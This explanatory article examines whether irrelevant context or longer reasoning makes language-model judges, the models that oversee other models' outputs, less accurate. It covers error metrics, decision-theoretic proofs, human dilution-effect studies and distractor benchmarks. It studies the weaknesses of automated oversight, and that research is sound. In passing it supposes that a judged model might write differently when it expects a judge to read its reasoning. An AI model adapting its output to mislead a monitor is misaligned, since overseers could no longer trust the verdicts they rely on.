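# Can more information make an AI overseer less accurate? Irrelevant context, long deliberation and the accuracy of language-model judges

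## What is an overseer shown, and how is its accuracy measured?

An overseer is any person or system that checks another system's work and reports whether it is acceptable. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write far more than people can check, so the overseer is often a second language model, which researchers call a judge. The judge reads an output and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. Showing a judge more information or letting it reason for longer can improve its verdicts, but can also make them worse.

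Language-model judges took over from human raters, who are slow and expensive, and from automatic formulas that count the words an output shares with a reference text. Those formulas work poorly for open-ended writing, where two good answers may share few words. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that a strong judge could agree with humans on the quality of chat answers about as often as humans agreed with each other. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) describes how others soon extended the method to summaries and translations. It also cites an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

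Some judges grade answers. A developer runs a new model on a set of test prompts, and the judge estimates how many responses pass or how many break a safety policy. Other judges compare a summary with the original article. Others review agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. These judges may read a plan or a single tool call as well as the finished work. In some systems, the agent then revises its work to address the judge's complaints, so a mistaken complaint can lead it to spoil work that was correct.

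Whoever builds the check decides what the judge sees. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes a scoring guide or a reference answer. Judges of summaries also get the source document. Standard templates have no slot for the policy the judged system had to follow or the tools it called.

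### The cost of a second floor

An example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of a missing document. The paper describes a corpus of nearly 18,000 responses by six language models, about a third of them answers to everyday questions. Each question came with three retrieved passages, and the models had to answer from those passages alone. Two human annotators independently read every response and marked any text that the passages contradicted or didn't support.

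In one case, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to put a second floor on their house. The assistant answered that its passages didn't allow it to work out a figure, and the annotators marked this reply as contradicting those passages. Kumar and colleagues gave the reply to a judge without the passages in three independent runs, and the judge found nothing wrong each time. When they attached the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and pointed to the first passage, which put a second-floor addition at $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly as much as $400 to $500.

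The first three verdicts are easy to understand. The reply is fluent and careful, and it declines to guess, as a good assistant does when its material doesn't contain the answer. If the passages really had lacked the answer, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether they did. Knowing about building prices wouldn't help either, because the error is in what the assistant claimed about three particular passages.

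A flip is a change in the judge's verdict on the same item when only the judge's input changes. This one went from wrong to right, and cases like it are why people expect more information to improve judgement. But the developer had attached the exact passages the reply had to respect. A single flip like this doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had attached something else.

### Five kinds of added information

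"More information" can mean five things, and the second-floor question can serve for all of them.

Source material is whatever the output had to respect. In this example it is the three passages, for a summary it is the article, and for an agent it includes the instruction. A reference answer is one that somebody has already verified, which the judge can compare with the answer under review. In the second-floor example, it might be two sentences with the price range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff include a reference answer in their grading task, where each judge receives a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions), a model's answer and the verified answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

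A judge given the source must find the relevant passage and compare the output against it. A judge given a reference answer has a shorter comparison to make, but it sees only one acceptable output and must work out whether a different one could also be acceptable. This is often difficult when the output is a summary, but rarely when it is the answer to an arithmetic problem.

The third kind is another model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The assistant's trace on the second-floor question might have revealed that it skipped the first passage, but it might equally have contained a smooth argument that no price was available. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) isolates this input by asking judges about the same answers with and without the trace.

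The fourth kind of text an overseer may see is a distractor, which is added text that does not bear on the right verdict. Outside experiments, hardly anyone adds distractors on purpose; they arrive with the relevant material. A search for the cost of a second floor may also return a page about kitchen cabinets, and a long article may contain thirty paragraphs unrelated to the claim being judged. Whether a text is a distractor depends on the claim, so the page about cabinets would be source material if the assistant had said something about cabinets.

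The fifth is the judge's own longer deliberation, and this one is not an input. A developer who adds a passage, a reference answer, a trace or a page about cabinets changes what the judge reads. A developer who asks for longer deliberation changes only what the judge does with it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff accordingly treat it as a setting, "reasoning effort", which they switch between low and medium while the question and the two answers stay the same. No amount of deliberation would have put the price range in front of the judge that lacked the passages. There is a complication, in that a model produces its reasoning as text and then conditions each new sentence on the earlier ones, so the judge does in a sense read its own notes. Those notes hold nothing about the case beyond what the judge drew from its input and its training. (If the judge may run a search while it reasons, the search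 results are new inputs and belong under one of the first four kinds.)

Researchers suspect that such additions do harm in three ways. Distraction occurs when irrelevant text draws the judge's attention away from relevant text. In over-analysis, a judge that has already reached the right verdict keeps reasoning and abandons it. Finally, a mistake near the start of a trace, whether the judge's own or another model's, can become a premise for later steps, which may be coherent but still wrong.

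### Counting a judge's mistakes

To find out whether an input helps, one has to count mistakes, and a judge can make two kinds. It can miss a fault, or it can flag something acceptable. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge finds. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of acceptable items left alone:

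balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some papers use the medical-testing terms "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for the share of acceptable items that the overseer doesn't flag.

The following verdicts are invented. Three judges read the same 100 answers, of which 94 are right and 6 are faulty.

| | Accepts everything | Flags everything | Reads with some care |
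|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged (of 6) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Right answers flagged (of 94) | 0 | 94 | 14 |
| Plain accuracy | 94% | 6% | 85% |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 |

The first judge is correct 94% of the time but has never found a fault. Its plain accuracy is nine points higher than that of the only judge in the table that can tell faulty answers from correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is the same as that of the judge that flags everything, which is appropriate because neither can tell the two kinds of answer apart.

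Something close to this happened when Tu and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, judge 500 answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Of those answers, 94% were right. The judge's accuracy was 75.2% when it saw only the answers and 94.6% when it also saw the reasoning traces. These percentages imply that, without the traces, the judge caught 18 of the 30 wrong answers and wrongly rejected 112 of the 470 right ones. With the traces, it caught only 4 wrong answers and rejected one right one. Plain accuracy doesn't show this drop in errors caught, but balanced accuracy does, falling from 0.68 to 0.57. Thirty wrong answers are too few to measure recall precisely, but a drop from 18 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

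Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer the balanced measure when judges serve to compare systems. Suppose a system produces faulty outputs at a true rate x, and a judge with recall R and false-positive rate F reads them. The judge will report faults at the rate

y = R·x + F·(1 − x) = F + (R − F)·x

If two systems have different true fault rates, the difference the judge reports is the true difference multiplied by R − F. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the careful judge in the table it is about 0.68. Given two systems with true fault rates of 10% and 20%, that judge would report roughly 22% and 29%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right and the gap is about 7 points instead of 10. For the judge that accepts everything, the factor is zero, so it reports the same rate for every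 system. These calculations assume that R and F are the same for both systems, which is doubtful when one writes more persuasively than the other.

Balanced accuracy also involves a value judgement, because it gives equal weight to the share of faults missed and the share of sound responses wrongly flagged. Collot and colleagues report a case in which two judges read 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms; the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better, and for comparing systems they are probably right. But a team that pays a person to check every flag might reasonably prefer the second, since the first requires 80 more reviews to find 16 more violations. Collot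 and colleagues want a single number because a pair of numbers can leave two judges unranked. Recall and the false-alarm rate are still worth reporting separately when studying the effect of an added input, because the input can raise both and leave balanced accuracy almost unchanged.

Precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, is also common in this literature but needs more caution, because it depends on how many of the answers are faulty. The careful judge in the table is right in only 5 of its 19 flags. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would be right in about 85% of its flags on a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct answers.

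Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judge designs, which ran ten models under different prompts and reasoning settings, and all scored between 92.7% and 98.3% on the exam questions. On the 124 items where at least 90% of the designs agreed but not all did, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 and two other models erred only by rejecting right ones. The accuracy figures call for some caution because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed.

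Accuracy is harder to measure when a judge returns a list of faults instead of a verdict. Recall is still the share of human-marked errors that appear on the list. But a judge can make any number of false complaints about one text, so there is no fixed total to divide them by, and Kumar and colleagues instead count false complaints per error-free answer. Someone must also decide whether a complaint refers to the error the annotators marked, and the human marks are themselves uncertain. Niu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether a response contained an error for 91.8% of responses, but agreed on the exact stretch of text for only 78.8%.

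## Can extra information make a judge worse in principle?

Free information can't make an ideal judge do worse on average. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", which answered a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had published ten years earlier. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the jockey alone or from everything she knows. Ayer asked why she should base her bet on the second figure when both may be correct given the evidence behind them. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds versions of Good's answer in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

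### Good's proof and Blackwell's comparison

Suppose a judge must accept or flag each response, and that 70 of every 100 responses are acceptable. If it knows nothing more, its best policy is to accept them all, which is right 70 times. Now suppose it can read a source passage before deciding, with no penalty for doing so. In this invented example, the passage and the responses are related as follows.

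| | Acceptable responses | Faulty responses |
|---|---|---|
| Passage seems to support the response | 60 | 10 |
| Passage seems to contradict the response | 10 | 20 |

When the passage seems to support the response, accepting is right 60 times and flagging 10, so the judge accepts. When the passage seems to contradict it, flagging is right 20 times and accepting 10, so the judge flags. The judge is now right 80 times out of 100. Suppose the passage were less informative, so that accepting was right 50 times and flagging 20 when it seemed to support the response, and accepting was right 20 times and flagging 10 when it seemed to contradict it. The judge would then do best to accept in both cases and would be right 70 times, as before.

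The general proof has the same shape. Let u(a, h) be the value of giving verdict a when the truth is h, and let e stand for what the judge might observe. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e)·u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e)·u(a, h)

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best verdict for each observation, and the right side is the expected value of choosing one verdict in advance. A judge that looks first could still give that one verdict after every observation, so it can't do worse, and it does better whenever some observation makes a different verdict preferable. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a country that lets each state pick its own tax regime from a national menu. Total income can't be lower than under the best single regime, because every state could pick that one.

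Good's guarantee holds on average, not in every case. A passage can mislead even a perfect reasoner about a particular response, so a single verdict that changes from right to wrong doesn't refute the guarantee.

The mathematician David Blackwell had already asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, starts from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than a second if, whatever the penalties for mistakes, a decision maker can attain with the first any risk attainable with the second. Blackwell's theorem links this to a simpler test, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states for Bayesian decision makers, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The first experiment is at least as good for all of them exactly when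 one can produce the second by adding randomness to the first.

Deleting a passage degrades the signal, so a response with its passage is always at least as informative as the response alone. Likewise, an article is at least as informative as any summary written from it alone. But Blackwell's test leaves many pairs unranked. For example, an article and a reference answer that draws on outside knowledge may each contain something the other lacks, in which case the better choice depends on the task.

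### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Good's proof assumes that looking at the extra information takes no money or time and doesn't mean missing other opportunities. It also assumes that looking doesn't change which verdict is right. That could fail if a model wrote its answers differently because it expected a judge to read its reasoning. The judge must choose the verdict with the highest expected value and update by conditionalization, replacing its probability for each hypothesis h with P(h | e) after observing e. Good's version treats the observation as certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to a reasoner who is uncertain about what it observed.

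Ahmed and Salow argue that even a reasoner who updates this way can do worse by looking at the evidence. In their example, a clock has a single hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. A glance identifies the position only to within one step on either side. Before looking, a person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so neither is worth buying while she thinks odd and even are equally likely. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance, she knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, and she can foresee this, so she would do better not to look.

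The example depends on two disputable claims. The first is that a person can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand is at 53, the only position that produces that evidence. The second is that she treats the three positions as equally likely. If she were 80% confident in the middle one, a glance would help her.

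A language-model judge is more likely to fail at a simpler requirement of conditionalization, which is to give each passage exactly the weight it deserves. A page about kitchen cabinets may deserve none, but the judge can't set it aside as a person can, because the whole input enters the calculation that produces its verdict. Training can teach a model to give irrelevant text little influence, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the influence will be zero. Good's proof depends on the judge always being able to ignore the added information, so its guarantee doesn't cover a judge that can't reliably do so.

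### A judge with two cues

An example with two cues is enough to show how extra information can make a judge less accurate. Suppose the first cue is the judge's own reading of a response, which points to the right verdict with probability s = 0.8. An added document supplies the second cue, which is right with probability q. The cues are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true verdict, whether one is right doesn't affect the probability that the other is. When the cues agree, the judge gives the verdict they share. When they disagree, the judge follows the second cue with probability w.

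The judge is then right in three situations: both cues are right; only the first is right and the judge stays with it; or only the second is right and the judge switches to it. Adding these up gives

accuracy = s·q + (1 − w)·s·(1 − q) + w·(1 − s)·q = s − w(s − q)

Suppose the second cue is worthless (q = 0.5) and the judge follows it in a quarter of disagreements (w = 0.25). Accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge's own reading is right on 800. The cue contradicts it on 400 of those, and the judge follows the cue on 100, turning right verdicts into wrong ones. The judge's own reading is wrong on the other 200 responses. The cue is right on 100 of those, and the judge follows it on 25, which leaves a net loss of 75 correct verdicts.

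| Second cue is right | Judge that follows it in 25% of disagreements | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 72.5% | 80% |
| 70% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 90% |

In the second row, a cue that is right 70% of the time makes the limited judge less accurate, even though it contains information. The cue doesn't make the ideal judge more accurate, because that judge always trusts its own better reading when the two disagree. But the ideal judge does learn how sure to be, since its reading is right about 90% of the time when the cue agrees and about 63% when it doesn't. That would be useful if the judge could send doubtful cases to a person.

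A worthless cue can also raise a judge's recall while lowering its balanced accuracy. Suppose the added text always suggests that the response is faulty, and the judge's own reading is right 80% of the time on both faulty and acceptable responses. With w = 0.25, recall rises from 80% to 85%, but the false-positive rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.725, the same loss as from the random cue. A developer who measured only recall would conclude that the added text had helped.

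The formula doesn't require the cues to be independent. Whatever their relationship, the share of items on which only the first cue is right exceeds the share on which only the second is right by exactly s − q. The stronger assumption is that w is the same in both situations. A judge that can often tell when the second cue is right will do better. If the judge follows the 70% cue in 60% of the disagreements where that cue is right but only 10% of those where it is wrong, accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. Whether added information helps therefore depends partly on the judge's skill at recognizing which information to use, which a single value of w can't capture.

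### Information a limited judge can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures how much one thing reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a limit of this measure with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. They contain as much Shannon information about his plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code, but they reveal almost nothing to someone who can't break it.

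Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. If the true answer is y, the rule pays a penalty of −log f[x](y). In base 2, giving the true answer a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and giving it 0.8 costs about 0.32. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. The usable information in the input is the difference:

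I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. If V is smaller, its rules may be unable to use much of the Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this happens when a representation encodes the answer in a form too nonlinear for a simple reader to decode.

The two measures disagree about filtering. In Shannon's theory, the data-processing inequality rules out any gain from processing an input. If t is any function of the input X, then

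I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A program that picks one paragraph out of a long article can't add Shannon information about the right verdict, so an ideal judge would never need it. Processing can, however, increase usable information. Decrypting a text, for example, adds no Shannon information but makes the text readable. Similarly, selecting the paragraph that bears on a claim can give a limited judge more usable information than the whole article does. But if the program drops the decisive paragraph, the judge can't recover the lost information, however long it reasons about what remains.

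Deliberation is also a kind of processing. Thinking longer about the same input can make a limited judge more accurate, because it may need several steps to find that a total doesn't add up. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from this, because it would already have drawn every conclusion the input supports.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can't be negative, even when an input might confuse the reader, as long as V satisfies a condition they call optional ignorance. For every prediction that a rule in V can make, V must also contain a rule that makes that prediction whatever the input is. This is another form of Good's option to ignore the addition, and it has the same effect. Many machine-learning models meet the condition, often because setting some of their weights to zero makes them ignore an input. But a developer who calls a finished judge through a web service can't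 reset its weights. The judge is one fixed rule, so an extra document can raise its average penalty.

A related measure for single items, pointwise usable information, compares the penalty on one case with and without the input. If the right verdict had a probability of 0.8 without a document and 0.4 with it, the value is −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model does better by ignoring the input. One negative value is not a concern, because sound evidence sometimes misleads. But if the average over many items is negative for a fixed judge, the judge is handling the input badly.

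### People who know too much

Psychologists have studied the same failure in people. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley called it the dilution effect. Participants who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions about his grades. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, they moved their predictions towards the average.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. They had other students rate the facts, kept as irrelevant only those that at least 80% considered worthless for the prediction, and checked that these stayed uninformative when combined. Participants predicted the grade average of a student named Robert, and were allowed to answer 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had nothing useful to go on. Those who knew only Robert's study hours placed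 him 0.58 points from that average. Those who also learned irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis and that he described himself as cheerful, placed him 0.32 points from it.

Half the participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview afterwards, and this enlarged the effect. When irrelevant facts were added, their predictions went from 0.62 points away from the average to 0.11. The notes they wrote beforehand suggest why. One participant learned that Robert had never dated the same person for more than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability, and concluded that his grades would suffer. Accountability did help when the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, because accountable participants made more use of them. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that accountability made people use more information without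 making them better at telling which information was useful.

These results show how far predictions moved, but not whether they became less accurate. Robert is an invented student with no real grades, and people may have relied too much on study hours to begin with, in which case a shift towards the average could even be an improvement. Shanteau avoided this problem in a 1975 experiment with beads, where the correct probability can be calculated. An experimenter drew beads, with replacement, from either Box A, which was 70% white and 30% red, or Box B, which was the reverse. After two white beads, the correct probability of Box A is about 84%. Drawing one more white bead and one red bead leaves that probability unchanged, as does another such pair. Participants' average estimate was 69.3% after the first two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six. They were too cautious from the start,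 and the uninformative pairs moved them further from the correct probability. But their average estimate still favoured Box A, so a judge that returned only a yes or no would have given the same answer. Dilution changes such a verdict only when it moves confidence across the decision threshold.

The student experiments can be read more charitably. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, so a participant who reads that Robert plays tennis may reasonably suppose that the experimenter mentioned it for a reason. Igou and Bless tested this in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) by giving participants favourable or unfavourable information about a product. Irrelevant details weakened the influence of this information, but not when participants had reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

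Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found little support for the conversational explanation. His own experiment with 224 people found no support for it either, and only participants with a strong personal need for structure showed the dilution effect. A meta-analysis of earlier studies also suggested that the effect doesn't depend on conversational rules. Igou defended the original research and criticized Kemmelmeier's alternative the same year, and Kemmelmeier replied.

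In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to make the evidence seem to come from someone other than the experimenter. In their study, 185 people read about a fatal assault in Paris and estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed it. Some then learned that he had threatened the victim. Others learned about the threats and also that he walked with long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. When named witnesses supplied these facts, the threats alone raised the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, while the threats with the irrelevant details lowered it by about 1. Without named witnesses, the average rose by about 9 points with the threats alone and about 5 with the irrelevant details added.

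This weakens the conversational explanation but doesn't rule it out, because participants could still assume that whoever summarized the case had kept the details for a reason. The witnesses also differed in reliability, with a reliable one reporting the threats and an unreliable one describing the clothes. In a second study, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses for half the participants and found no dilution in that group. But there was little to dilute, since the unreliable witness's account of the threats had lowered the estimates of guilt.

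The effect of an irrelevant detail also depends on its content. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that such details work by changing how well a person seems to fit a category. On this account, a detail that makes Robert a less typical hard-working student weakens the prediction, and one that makes him more typical can strengthen it.

If people respond to added facts because they infer that someone chose them, their response is reasonable. But it doesn't suit an automatic checking system, where a search program may attach documents that nobody has read. A judge that treats each one as a deliberate hint will give weight to material that was included by chance.

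More information can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real young man's life history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 five-option multiple-choice questions about him. Their accuracy began at 26% and ended at 28%, where guessing would give 20%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The extra pages did not measurably reduce these judges' accuracy, but they made the judges' confidence a worse guide to it. An overseer's growing confidence is therefore weak evidence that an added document has helped.

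In a 2013 study of unstructured interviews by Dana, Dawes and Peterson, students predicted the grade averages of two fellow students from background information that included past grades, and interviewed one of the two. When checked against actual grades, their predictions were less accurate for the person they had interviewed, even though they still had that person's past grades and could have relied on those alone. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, but their interviewers were as confident in their impressions as those who heard honest answers. In a further study, participants ranked a random interview above no interview.

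## Does irrelevant text mislead current models, and what happens inside them?

Irrelevant text changes some of the answers that language models give, although the strongest recent models lose little accuracy on average. Most experiments have models solve problems rather than judge solutions. The findings should carry over in part, because these judges are also language models and receive the output, the source material and any distractors as one continuous text. But the size of the effect may differ, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and a small disturbance may not change the verdict if the judge has only two to choose from. We also can't tell from a fall in problem-solving accuracy whether a distracted judge would miss more faults or flag more acceptable work.

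### One irrelevant sentence

Research on this question often starts from GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant text added. Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They took 100 problems from GSM8K and added sentences, one at a time, that didn't change the answer. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. In the altered version, her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months and reached an answer of $960.

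OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, solved 95% of the original problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with irrelevant sentences added. There were about 40 versions of each problem, and Codex solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. It always wrote its most probable next word, so these differences come from the added sentences and not from random variation in its answers. Accuracy was lower when the added sentences were on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when they were on another topic (80.7%). It was also lower when they were about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem (68.3%) than when they were about a stranger (76.6%).

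Part of the fall in accuracy may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and a model that barely solves a problem might fail after any rewording. The added sentence also made the problem longer and supplied a plausible but useless fact. Later experiments test these two changes separately.

### Length without distraction

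In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each problem into evidence and a question, with filler between them. In the simplest task, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other tasks came from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

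They tried three kinds of filler on two small open models. Essays by the investor Paul Graham were the most distracting. Blank spaces have the same length but say nothing. With masked filler, they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, so that it could read only the evidence and the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with about 30,000 tokens of filler. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

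| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: essays | spaces | masked | Mistral-7B: essays | spaces | masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

Both models still lost between 7 and 50 points when the filler was blank spaces or was masked, so distracting content can't explain those losses. A failure to find the evidence doesn't explain all of them either. In separate runs, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite the problem word for word. Llama did so perfectly for 97% of the MMLU questions, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays added, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24 points with the essays. Mistral's recitation got much worse at that length, so a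 failure to find the evidence remains a possible cause of its losses.

The paper's title attributes the losses to length alone, which is slightly more than the experiments show. Masking removes the filler's content but leaves the evidence far from the question. Du and colleagues also put blank spaces before the evidence, which kept it next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, but the models could attend to the spaces. No test removed both the distance and the visible filler. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, which gives a model more practice with some positions in a text than with others.

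If training is responsible, models better trained for long inputs should lose less accuracy, and the larger commercial models did. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU, and it added up the variables perfectly. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The published results for a Claude model are hard to use because they give identical figures for two different tasks. These models are now old, and a judge built on a newer one may lose even less. But a small open model is a common choice for a cheap judge, and 30,000 tokens of harmless material could make it much less accurate.

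### Passages on the right topic

A search program returns passages that share words with the query, and some of these are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how much harm such passages do as their share of a long input grows.

Gao and colleagues gave models questions, each with one passage that contained the answer, shuffled among enough others to fill up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the others were hard distractors, passages that a keyword search had found for that question and a model had checked to make sure they didn't give the answer away. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The researchers kept the total length fixed and raised the hard distractors' share from zero to 100%. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of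 the total drop in accuracy, compared with the 10% it would have caused if every hard distractor did equal harm. Accuracy also dropped early for Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

Each measurement uses 200 questions, so any single percentage is rough, and in a few settings the first 10% did no extra harm. Ten percent of 128,000 tokens is also about a hundred passages, whereas the judge of the second-floor question received three. The curve shows that harm levels off in very long inputs, but it doesn't show the effect of one misleading passage among five.

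Gao and colleagues also compared the effect of misleading text with the effect of length. They started from inputs of 131,000 tokens and removed about 20,000 at a time. In the first series, 80% of the distractors were hard, and they removed only hard ones. In the second, 80% were random passages, and they removed only those. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, so the improvement came from shortening the input, not from the choice of what to remove. That choice mattered only at the end, at 27,000 tokens, when the models did better in the first series, where hard distractors made up 3% of the filler, than in the second, where they made up 97%.

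This study itself used a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether each response was right. Gao and colleagues gave it the question, the correct answer, the response and the passage containing the answer, but none of the distractors. They checked 400 cases by hand and found that it had wrongly rejected 17 responses.

### Meaningless words

Meaningless text should be the weakest distractor. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made pseudo-words from random letters and put 10,000 tokens of them before questions from four tests. They tried ten such strings with each question, and sampled 20 answers with added text and 20 without.

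For each question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the pseudo-words minus the share without them. The mean of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

instability = mean of |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = mean fall in accuracy over the 10% of questions that the added text hurts most

Suppose the pseudo-words lower a model's success rate on one question from 90% to 40% and raise it on another from 40% to 90%. The average change is zero, but the instability is 50 points. Because sampled answers vary, both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the amount due to chance and subtracted it. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

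| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Fall in the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

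GPT-5.5 did well. Its average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests, and its instability never exceeded 4.9. Changes in individual verdicts that cancel out in the average would do little harm to someone using a judge to estimate what share of 1,000 responses is acceptable. They matter more when each verdict triggers an action, such as blocking a payment or sending an agent back to redo its work. Some other models' average accuracy changed more. The pseudo-words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 5.9 points on short factual questions.

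Even ten tokens of pseudo-words measurably affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The effect generally grew with length, though for GPT-5.5 the damage to the worst-affected questions stopped growing after 100 tokens. Text that was more natural also disturbed GPT-5.4. A history of twenty unrelated questions and answers from the same test caused the most instability. A judge that grades many responses in one long conversation has a very similar history in its context.

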